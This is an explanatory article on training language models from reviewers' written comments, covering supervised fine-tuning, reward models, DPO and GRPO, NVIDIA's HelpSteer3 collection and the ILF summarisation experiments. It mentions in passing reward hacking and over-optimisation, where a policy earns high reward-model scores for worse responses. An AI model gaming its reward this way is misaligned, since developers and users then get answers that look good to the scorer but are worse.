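# Using free-text human feedback in training language models: supervised fine-tuning versus reward modelling

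## What a written comment holds and where it can enter training

Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT start with a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and train it further to give useful answers. Much of this further training depends on reviewers, who read the model's responses and judge them. Most often, a reviewer compares two responses to the same question and marks the better one. Some developers and researchers also collect comments, free text in which reviewers explain what is wrong with a response and what would improve it.

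Comments can shape the model by two routes. On the supervised route, developers turn comments into text and train the model to imitate it, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On the reward route, they use comments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new responses. Developers then use the scores to train the first model or to select among its answers. Researchers call the model that answers users the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward.

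### Three judgements and one bit

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure medicine. The model gives a short, readable answer that says yes and, in the last line, suggests asking a pharmacist. The reviewer writes that the answer is clear but wrongly calls the combination safe and buries the advice about the pharmacist.

The reviewer's comment is medically correct. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* lists drugs for high blood pressure among those that people should mention to a doctor before taking ibuprofen. The danger depends on the drug. According to Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a patient guide from New Zealand, the combination that can damage the kidneys is an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen with a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker. Beta blockers and calcium channel blockers may be less harmful,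 though the guide still urges great caution. *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* cites a meta-analysis of over two million people in which the three-drug combination was associated with about twice the risk of acute kidney injury. A good correction should therefore name the risky combinations and move the mention of the pharmacist to the top, as well as change the yes to a no.

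The comment contains three judgements, one of them favourable. A developer who reads it learns what to correct, what to move, and that the plain style should stay.

The same reviewer might instead have been asked only to choose between this response and a second one, which gives the right warning in a muddled paragraph. If she picked the second, her choice would be recorded as a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, and only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If an observer could have predicted the winner with 90% confidence, the choice conveys about 0.47 bits on average. Three independent yes-or-no judgements can convey up to three bits, and the comment also shows which qualities the reviewer thought worth mentioning. The preference pair doesn't show that she chose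 the second response for its warning and despite its muddled writing.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) say they worked with comments because each comparison conveys little about what people want. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) place written feedback between the single bit of a preference label and the full demonstration of a right answer, which costs far more to collect.

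Counting bits somewhat overstates how informative comments are, because many of the bits in an English sentence encode its wording and have no bearing on the quality of the response. A comment such as "could be better" may convey less than a choice between two responses would. Over thousands of comparisons, clear responses will also tend to beat muddled ones where little else differs, so a model can learn the preference for clarity without comments. The advantage of a comment is that it gives both the judgement and the reason for it in a single case.

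### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce a given target text. For a prompt x and a target y, the training lowers the quantity

loss = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π assigns to the target. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token of the target. A token to which the policy gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0. Training therefore pushes hardest on the words that the policy was least inclined to produce. The loss is the same as in the model's original training on large bodies of text, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, except that developers leave the prompt out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers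 and not questions. Only the text to imitate enters the calculation. If a developer trains the policy on a corrected ibuprofen answer, the false yes appears nowhere in the loss, and it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. Reviewers rarely supply such scores themselves. They supply preference pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, links the two:

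P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the score of the response reviewers chose relative to the one they rejected. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. Each response gets a single score, which has to combine the ibuprofen answer's clarity, its error and its misplaced advice.

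Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning can train the policy on the policy's own output. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the reviewers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes the usual course of such training: people like the responses better at first, but eventually over-optimisation sets in, meaning that the score still rises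 while the reviewers judge the responses to be getting worse.

Several algorithms can carry out this maximisation. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt the policy generates a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's score with the average of its group:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

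If four answers to the ibuprofen question score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The algorithm makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and limits the size of each update. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so if the clear but wrong answer scores below the average, training makes its clear sentences less likely along with the false one.

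A group in which all responses score the same yields no advantage, so the policy learns nothing from it. Song and colleagues calculated that when each of N responses is either right, with probability p, or wrong, all of them score the same with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. (They derived this for corrected second attempts, but it holds for any such group.) If the policy gets a question right 5% of the time, a group of eight will all score the same about two times in three. Comments are most useful in these cases, because a reviewer can point to the error in a wrong answer even when there is no right one to compare it with.

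Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that best satisfies the penalised objective above has an exact form,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its frozen copy:

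loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. It controls only the gap between them, and Lambert notes that in practice both can become less likely, the rejected one by more.

### From dialogue feedback to language models

Researchers were training dialogue systems on feedback in words before today's assistants existed, including Weston and Li and colleagues in 2016 and Hancock and colleagues in 2019. According to Scheurer and colleagues, this early work used the feedback to rank candidate outputs rather than to generate new ones. Meanwhile, comparisons became the standard form of feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play, and in 2019 researchers applied the same idea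 to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual method in 2022: supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model trained on comparisons, then reinforcement learning. DPO followed in 2023. Scheurer and colleagues had returned to written comments, also in 2022, when the largest versions of GPT-3 could now rewrite a text as a comment directed with some regularity. By 2026 researchers were using written feedback to train both the policy and the reward model.

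### Four ways into training

Users want a good answer at the first attempt, when no reviewer is there to comment on it, so comments have to affect the model during training. (Developers can also use feedback to improve the instructions a system receives, without changing the model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* lists several such techniques and describes them as needing fewer examples than training does.) There are four main ways to use comments in training.

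| Way in | What becomes of the ibuprofen comment | Model that learns | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | A corrected answer, with the warning and the pharmacist first | Policy | SFT on the corrected answer |
| Train the policy on the comment | Text for the policy to predict, or extra input that helps it answer better during training | Policy | Next-token prediction or self-distillation, sometimes alongside reinforcement learning |
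| Turn the comment into labels | Separate marks for clarity, accuracy and placement, or a preference pair | Usually a reward model | Bradley–Terry loss or a similar one |
| Teach a reward model to give reasons | A model answer, or a check, for the reward model's own written assessment | Generative reward model | SFT or reinforcement learning |

In the revise-and-imitate approach, a language model receives the prompt, the response and the comment and writes a revision. Developers then train the policy on the revision alone. Scheurer and colleagues proposed a version that adds a filter to pick the best of many revisions. Later work calls the approach imitation learning from language feedback.

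The second way keeps the comment itself in the training. Song and colleagues tested two forms. In one, the policy learns to predict the feedback that a response will receive. In the other, self-distillation, the policy answers again with the feedback in its input, and training moves the answers it gives without feedback towards these new ones. The two ways overlap, because they show that fine-tuning on successful revisions, which belongs to the first way, is a special case of their self-distillation objective. Their feedback came from an automated judge, so the experiments apply to human comments only by analogy.

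Reducing a comment to labels is the most compact way to use it, and how much is lost depends on the number of labels. A single preference label would record only one bit, which answer the reviewer preferred. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a richer scheme, in which people compare two recordings of a robot at work and state a preference on each of several qualities, which they can name in their own words. One reward model then takes the name of a quality as part of its input and scores the recording on that quality. For the two ibuprofen answers, this scheme would record that the reviewer preferred the first for clarity and the second for accuracy.

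The fourth way uses generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. The reviewer's reasons can then serve as a standard for the reasons the model writes.

### What is trained, and how

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a training method and a reward model is a component, so developers can use both, although people often present them as alternatives. In rejection sampling, a reward model scores many candidate responses, the developer keeps the best ones, and SFT then trains the policy on them. A reward model can itself be trained with SFT, if it learns to imitate written assessments, or with reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, used GRPO to train a generative reward model on 164,000 preference pairs. DPO has no separate reward model, yet Lambert holds that it "is learning a reward model at its core",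 since the policy's own probabilities serve as the scores.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies methods separately by kind of reward model and by learning strategy. This separation matters when interpreting the evidence. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalises far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning on instructions, but that comparison changes the method, the data and the presence of a reward model all at once, so it cannot show what developers should do with a given set of comments.

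It is more useful to ask which model should learn the reviewer's judgement, the policy that writes the answers or the reward model that scores them. If the policy learns it, the judgement directly affects every answer, with no intermediate score that could lose detail or be exploited. If a reward model learns it, developers can apply the judgement repeatedly to responses that no reviewer has read. Wu says that trained reward models evaluate flexibly, generalise and can be reused across tasks, but lists overfitting, bias and reward hacking (high scores for bad responses) among their drawbacks. Both options depend on how well the model generalises from the reviewer's correction. For example, a user who has asked about ibuprofen may well ask next about naproxen, which belongs to the same family of drugs. A policy trained on the corrected ibuprofen answer has to produce the right warning for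 naproxen unaided. A reward model only has to recognise that the warning is missing, but it must do so reliably enough for the policy to learn from its scores.

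## Collecting comments that can be used for training

Before training, a developer has to decide who will write the comments, whether each reviewer will see one response or two, what instructions to give, and what to record alongside each comment. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to fix, because the reviewers are usually no longer available by the time the developer finds that a method also needs a score or a rewrite.

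*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one such collection in detail. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote comments on chatbot responses. After cleaning, the dataset covers 81,642 responses, or roughly 245,000 comments at three per response.

### Who comments, and on how many responses

NVIDIA hired reviewers through two contractors. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited them for general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated recruited them for questions in other languages. Science reviewers needed a relevant degree, and programming reviewers needed experience as software engineers. Reviewers could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model, because its output would then have been recorded as human feedback.

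*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a companion paper by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), gives the reviewers' full instructions. Reviewers had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the ibuprofen question would have produced no comment. A developer who wants comments on medical answers has to recruit pharmacists or doctors separately.

Each reviewer commented on two responses to the same prompt, from different models, and could read both before finishing either comment. According to Wang and colleagues, this kept reviewers from being too harsh about minor problems. NVIDIA didn't allow either comment to mention the other response. This matters for supervised fine-tuning because a comment like "clearer than the other one" doesn't help a model rewrite the response. Reviewers then ranked the two responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and justified the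 ranking separately in 10 to 50 words. The same session therefore produced both comments for revision and a comparison for a reward model.

### What the instructions do to a comment

NVIDIA asked reviewers for 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, beginning with "The response is not helpful" or the same phrase with "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" in place of "not". Reviewers had to avoid vague statements, lists and the first person. The fixed opening gives every comment a machine-readable score on a five-point scale, and NVIDIA's later filters depend on it. The average comment was 438 characters, or about 70 words, which is close to the minimum.

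Length limits affect which judgements reviewers write down. In the companion data, justifications for rankings averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in an earlier NVIDIA collection that had no one-or-two-sentence limit. Wang and colleagues searched both sets for words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and found them in 49% of the short justifications and 68% of the long ones. The two collections also differed in their prompts, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. Even so, if a short comment doesn't mention a quality, that is only weak evidence that the reviewer was satisfied with it.

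Reviewers also tend to comment on what their instructions mention. NVIDIA told programming reviewers to check whether code had enough explanatory notes, and 38% of their justifications referred to length and detail, compared with 31% for general questions.

### What to record beside the comment

Each of the four ways to train on comments needs something more than the comment.

| Use of the comment | What else to record | Reason |
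|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | An edited response and a summary of the changes | To check that the edit followed the comment |
| Train the policy on the comment | The whole conversation and the exact response | The comment makes sense only beside the text it criticises |
| Turn the comment into labels | A second response, a preference, and a rating for each quality | Bradley–Terry training needs pairs, and the ratings can check the labels |
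| Teach a reward model to give reasons | An overall score or preference from the same reviewer | To check the verdict that follows the model's reasons |

NVIDIA's form covered most of this. Reviewers rated correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ticked boxes for specific faults such as incorrect or missing information. If the rules had allowed medical questions, a reviewer could have rated the ibuprofen answer high for coherence and low for correctness.

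Reviewers can also mark where a fault lies. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers highlight each error in an answer, classify it as irrelevant, false or incomplete, and then rewrite the answer. The whole task took about as long as comparing pairs of answers. Two workers who marked the same 300 answers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained one. Workers also agreed more on each type of error than on which of two answers was better overall. It therefore makes sense to ask commenters to name the faulty sentence, but it is pointless to train on the exact boundaries of their highlights.

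### What the filters remove

Three to five people commented on each HelpSteer3 response, and NVIDIA kept only the comments from the three whose overall ratings were closest together. Wang and colleagues say that outliers tend to be mistaken, based on their own reading of early comments. Their example of an outlier is a reviewer who finds a response slightly helpful when four others find it perfectly helpful.

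The rule can also remove the best comment. Suppose five people review the ibuprofen answer. Four like its plain style and rate it mostly or perfectly helpful. The fifth, a pharmacist, knows about the drug interaction and rates it slightly helpful. The filter discards the pharmacist's comment, the only one that contains the correction, because it uses only ratings, which don't show whether a reviewer who disagrees is careless or better informed. A developer could instead send outlying comments to a specialist, at least when they contain a checkable factual claim.

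A second filter drops the response altogether if the three remaining ratings are still far apart, for example if one reviewer says "perfectly helpful" and another "slightly helpful". Wang and colleagues explain that such a gap usually means somebody overlooked or misunderstood something important. If so, the filter also discards the comments of the people who noticed it, and the training data lose some of the cases where careful judgement matters most.

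NVIDIA reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the rankings in the companion data, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It calculated this after these filters had removed outliers and the most disputed cases, so the figure overstates how much the original reviewers agreed.

NVIDIA did not send a response for editing if most reviewers found it perfectly helpful, since there was little to improve, or not helpful, since it needed a complete rewrite. It also removed individual comments that began with "perfectly helpful" from the editing data. The remaining comments mostly criticize middling answers. Praise, such as the remark that the ibuprofen answer's style should stay, remains only in comments that also contain criticism.

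Finally, a language model compared each comment with the editor's summary of changes and removed comments the editor seemed to have ignored. An average of 2.3 comments per response remained. If editors tend to ignore requests that take a lot of work, this step removes those requests from the data. The finished editing set has 14,461 responses, fewer than a fifth of the number with usable comments.

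### Why other people made the edits

NVIDIA gave the comments to a separate group of editors. At first, many editors disregarded the comments and made the changes they thought were needed. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the editors avoided acknowledging problems that would mean more work for them, whereas commenters lost nothing by pointing them out. The edits that ignored the comments shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the later, faithful edits lengthened them by 33.

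In one example, a reviewer of an answer about "tourism marriage" (weddings abroad) complained that a bullet point about unique experiences was too generic. The faithful edit removed only that point. The other edit also removed a point about the local economy and added advice on legal paperwork. Both edits might please a reader, but a policy trained on the second would learn the editor's preferences.

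Wu, Hu and colleagues had the same worker find the errors and rewrite the answer. This avoids misunderstandings between commenter and editor, but people may report fewer faults when they have to fix them. Separate editors seem better when the comments will also be used to train a reward model, because that training depends on the comments being complete.

### How comments mislead

People can write convincing reasons for a choice they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) paid 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses in 20 trials each and explain some of their choices. In four of the 20 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Their explanations of swapped choices were as long as genuine ones and took as long to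 write. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The deception was easier to miss because participants saw only one response on the explanation page. The choices were also hard, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56% of the time. Some explanations matched the original choice, which suggests that the writer partly remembered it. Still, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason led to the choice. HelpSteer3 is open to the same problem, because its reviewers settle on a rating before explaining it. Wu recommends that reviewers state their criteria before they choose. In practice, a developer could ask reviewers to list a response's faults before scoring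 it.

The harm from an invented reason depends on how it is used. If the fault it describes is real, a revision can still correct it. The harm is greater for a generative reward model that learns to imitate the reviewer's reasoning, because the model would learn to justify verdicts after the fact.

Fluent writing can also hide an error from a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model plant small errors in good answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Without comments, a large model repaired 86% of the damaged answers and a small one repaired 43%. With simulated comments, they repaired 96% and 78%. Comments that expose hidden errors are therefore valuable, particularly to weaker models,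 but the reviewer has to be able to spot the error. When people checked 110 of the attempted repairs, they marked 16 as outside their knowledge. Reviewers need a way to report that they don't know the subject, or they will judge the style instead.

A third problem is that comments can list small faults and miss the main one. Two people who read the same text often find different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one person marked 176 errors in a set of summaries and another marked 154, but their overlap scored only 0.20 out of 1 on a strict measure and 0.34 on a looser one. *Averaging Bias* (2026) also reports that people's labels for whether a whole summary is faithful to its source do not hold sentence by sentence. Neither result measures how serious the missed errors were. But with overlap this low, any single comment probably omits faults that another reviewer would have mentioned,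 so there is good reason to collect several per response.

Instructions can help reviewers decide which faults to prioritise. NVIDIA told reviewers who were ranking answers to weigh the effect of mistakes rather than count them. In its example, which asks who won football's Euro 2024, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that names England and gets both right. Developers could apply the same rule to comments by asking reviewers to begin with the fault that matters most to the user.

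### Comments that users make in conversation

Users also give feedback without being asked, such as when they tell a chatbot that it is wrong or rephrase a question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS (people testing chatbots) and WildChat (people using them for everyday tasks). More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, most of it negative. HelpSteer3 also takes many of its prompts from WildChat, but its comments come from people paid to comment on new responses rather than from the original users.

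A user knows what they wanted, while a paid reviewer has to guess it from the prompt. But users complain only about problems they notice, so someone who believes a false answer about ibuprofen has no reason to object. Usually only one user sees each response, so a developer can't compare several opinions.

Many user comments express personal preferences. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to decide which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them.

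Praise is even riskier. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. Feedback is also difficult to find. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to search conversations for it, but the model caught only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled set, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

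To test whether complaints are useful for training, Liu and colleagues took questions whose first answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the question alone or with the complaint included. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, the models trained on answers written with the complaint did better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, they did worse in all four. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8, for Mistral-7B trained on WildChat.

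A likely cause is that the training paired the original question with an answer to a wish the user expressed only later. A model trained this way on the pasta conversation would learn to give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that such training may discourage models from following clear instructions closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the comments are better than such results imply and that automatic judges undervalue them. They kept only complaints that should apply to everyone and had models revise 1,000 responses from real conversations, with and without the complaint. A large model resolved 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% and 26%. They then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, and asked a strong language model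 which revision was better. It chose the one that solved the problem in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

The figures for real conversations are unreliable because the language model that judged whether each problem was solved agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on the planted errors, where the correct answer was known, but the judge still picked the right revision in only 55% of cases for the large model, compared with 81% for the small one. So automatic judges miss real corrections, and a developer who relies on them may wrongly conclude that comments are useless. But this experiment tested revision, not training, so it doesn't show whether better-chosen complaints would eliminate the losses on WildBench. Until someone tests that, it is safer to discard personal wishes and praise before training on user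 comments, and to have people check a sample of the results.

### What developers have disclosed

NVIDIA used its reviewers' comments to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to write similar comments. It also trained another model on the human edits and released the data for commercial use. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* learned from rankings and scores, not from the written reasons.

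Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, directly or through contractors. Job advertisements don't show whether these specialists write comments, or which model the companies train on those comments.

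## Revising the response from the comment, then training on the revision

The revise-and-imitate approach uses each comment to produce a better answer, then trains the model on it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) named this approach imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested it on summarization and gave a mathematical argument for it.

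### The steps of the method

One round of ILF runs as follows:

1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A reviewer reads the answer and writes a comment.
3. A language model receives the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
4. A language model scores each revision for how well it meets the comment, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.
5. The developer fine-tunes the policy to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

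The developer can then collect comments on the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

To score a revision, Scheurer and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions whether the new text met the comment. They turned its answer into a number:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Here p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities the model gave each reply. If it gave "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the revision scored 0.75. The score depended on the question's wording, so they wrote five versions and averaged the scores.

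Suppose the reviewer's comment on the ibuprofen answer leads to three revisions. One adds the warning but leaves the mention of the pharmacist in the last line, another moves that mention up but still calls the combination safe, and a third corrects both. The developer keeps the third and pairs it with the user's question, leaving out the faulty answer and the comment.

### The derivation and its assumptions

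The argument for ILF starts from an ideal policy. Let R(x, y) be the quality of response y to prompt x, as people would judge it. The ideal policy gives each response a probability that rises with its quality:

p*(y | x) ∝ exp(R(x, y) / τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the ideal policy favours the best responses. Training should bring the real policy π close to p*, which means making KL(p* ‖ π) small. Since p* does not depend on π, this amounts to minimising

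loss = −Σ p*(y | x) log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, averaged over responses drawn from the ideal policy.

Nobody can draw responses from p*, so Scheurer and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution with samples from another. They draw responses from an easier distribution q and multiply each one's contribution to the loss by the weight p*(y | x) / q(y | x). The closer q is to p*, the fewer samples the estimate needs. Their q is the process of commenting and revising:

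q(y₁ | x) = Σ π(y₀ | x) · p(f | x, y₀) · ρ(y₁ | x, y₀, f)

The policy generates a draft y₀, the reviewer writes a comment f, and the revision model ρ generates a revision y₁. The sum runs over all drafts and comments. If the comments are good, the revisions should be closer to the ideal than the drafts.

Three assumptions lead from here to the simple recipe above.

- **All sampled revisions have the same probability under q.** Nobody can calculate q, so Scheurer and colleagues treat it as constant, on the grounds that good comments make all the revisions about equally good. But revision models have habits. Dividing by q would discount the kinds of revision that the model writes too often, and without that correction the policy picks up the habits too.
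- **A revision is good to the extent that it meets the comment.** This lets a language model estimate R by checking the revision against the comment. It fails when the reviewer missed the main fault, or when a revision meets the comment and spoils something else.
- **The temperature is close to zero.** Suppose two revisions score 0.9 and 0.7. At τ = 0.1 they receive 88% and 12% of the weight. At τ = 0.01 the better one receives practically all of it, so the developer can discard the other.

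The remaining term is −log π(y* | x), where y* is the best revision. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) restate the derivation in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* and note that this is ordinary supervised learning on the best revision for each prompt. The comments help by making good revisions easier to find.

The derivation also shows how ILF relates to reinforcement learning with a reward model. Both train the policy towards a distribution that favours high-reward responses, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also ties that distribution to the starting model, and it measures the distance between policy and target in the opposite direction. The direction used in ILF heavily penalises a policy that gives too little probability to any good response, so Scheurer and colleagues expect ILF to produce a variety of good outputs. Setting the temperature near zero weakens that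 expectation, because the policy is then trained on a single revision per prompt.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

The 2023 experiment used 5,000 Reddit posts. FeedME, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, wrote three short summaries of each. A worker chose the better of two, commented on the third, and wrote an ideal summary. Workers were asked to name the most important shortcoming in as few words as possible, and the average comment was 20 tokens long. About 77% of the comments concerned missing information and 16% concerned accuracy.

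FeedME then wrote five revisions of each of its summaries. OpenAI did not let outsiders fine-tune FeedME, so Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the plain version of GPT-3 instead. The comments therefore described the mistakes of a different model from the one being trained. Human evaluators ranked the trained model's summaries of 698 new posts against summaries written by people. The win rate is the share of posts on which the model's summary ranked higher, with ties counting as half.

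| Method | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% |
| SFT on FeedME's unrevised drafts | 27.3% |
| SFT on the workers' own summaries | 28.9% |
| SFT on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |

Revisions made better training data than the workers' summaries, which is surprising because evaluators preferred the workers' summaries to FeedME's drafts 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the policy could imitate revisions more closely because a similar model had written them. The revisions were indeed more predictable to GPT-3 than the workers' summaries. However, training on revisions moved the model further from its starting point than training on the workers' summaries did, which the researchers had not expected.

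The lead over human summaries is also small. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.4 points. In a second evaluation, the same two methods scored 36.0% and 35.4%. Revisions therefore probably worked about as well as human summaries. Collecting comments instead of summaries saved little time, since workers took an average of 183 seconds to write a comment and 196 to write an ideal summary.

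Selecting summaries with a reward model worked better than using any of the fine-tuned policies alone. Scheurer and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the workers' comparisons, sampled 64 summaries of each test post from FeedME, and used the reward model to pick one. In the second evaluation, the selected summaries had a win rate of 45.1% against the human-written ones, compared with 36.0% for ILF. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the ILF policy, the win rate rose to 50.8%, about level with the human writers.

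The reward model was trained on comparisons, not comments, so these numbers don't show that a reward model makes better use of comments. Each comparison took workers 62 seconds, a third of the time a comment took. The reward model also needed 64 summaries per post at test time, while the ILF policy generated one. The combined system beat the reward model alone by 5.7 points, but some of that gain may come from fine-tuning in general, because the experiment had no run in which the reward model picked from the outputs of a policy fine-tuned on unrevised drafts or human summaries.

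The number and style of comments matter too. In their 2022 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues reported a 51% win rate from just 100 comments, but this was against summaries written by Reddit users. The paid workers' summaries beat Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. The researchers also wrote the comments, which said how to improve each summary, and judged the results themselves. In the 2023 experiment, ILF reached 19.6% with 100 comments from paid workers, level with training on unrevised drafts and below FeedME itself.

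Scheurer and colleagues tested whether repeating the process helps by comparing three rounds of 100 comments each with a single round of 300. A policy fine-tuned further in each round did about as well as the single-round policy, winning 50.9% of comparisons. When they pooled the revisions from all three rounds and retrained GPT-3 from scratch, it won 55.6%. They suspect that the continually trained policy forgot what it had learned in earlier rounds. A developer who runs several rounds would probably do better to keep the old revisions and retrain from scratch on all of them.

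### What the comment adds to the revision

A language model can often improve a text without any comment, so better revisions don't prove that the comments helped. To test whether they did, Scheurer and colleagues asked FeedME to improve its drafts with and without the comment.

| Version of the summary | Preferred to the draft | Fixed the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
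| Revision with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five revisions with the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Worker's own summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

Revisions made with the comment beat the draft 63.9% of the time, and revisions made without it did so 59.4% of the time. A revision no better than the draft would win half the time, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on the reviewer. The comment had a much larger effect on whether the revision fixed the fault that the reviewer considered most important, so it mainly helped by directing the revision model to a particular fault.

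Scheurer and colleagues did not fine-tune a policy on revisions written without comments, which is the comparison a developer would most want. Without it, we can't tell how much of ILF's small advantage came from the reviewers' comments.

The step that selects the best revision was also weak. Evaluators preferred the highest-scoring revision to a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision and 63% for the one chosen by the reward model trained on comparisons. Longer summaries probably did tend to be better, since most comments were about missing information, but a policy trained on such revisions may learn to write more without learning what to include. The 2022 method, which chose the revision whose wording was most similar to the comment, did no better than chance on the workers' more varied comments.

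Revision models have improved since GPT-3. Scheurer and colleagues told models to delete up to three named words from a sentence and leave the rest alone. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined 50 revisions by each of three later models and measured the average share of feedback points each model carried out. The average was 92% for GPT-4, 96% for a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and 69% for a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion. However, the feedback was unusually easy to follow. A language model wrote it, and each point named a factual error in a summary, explained it and suggested a correction.

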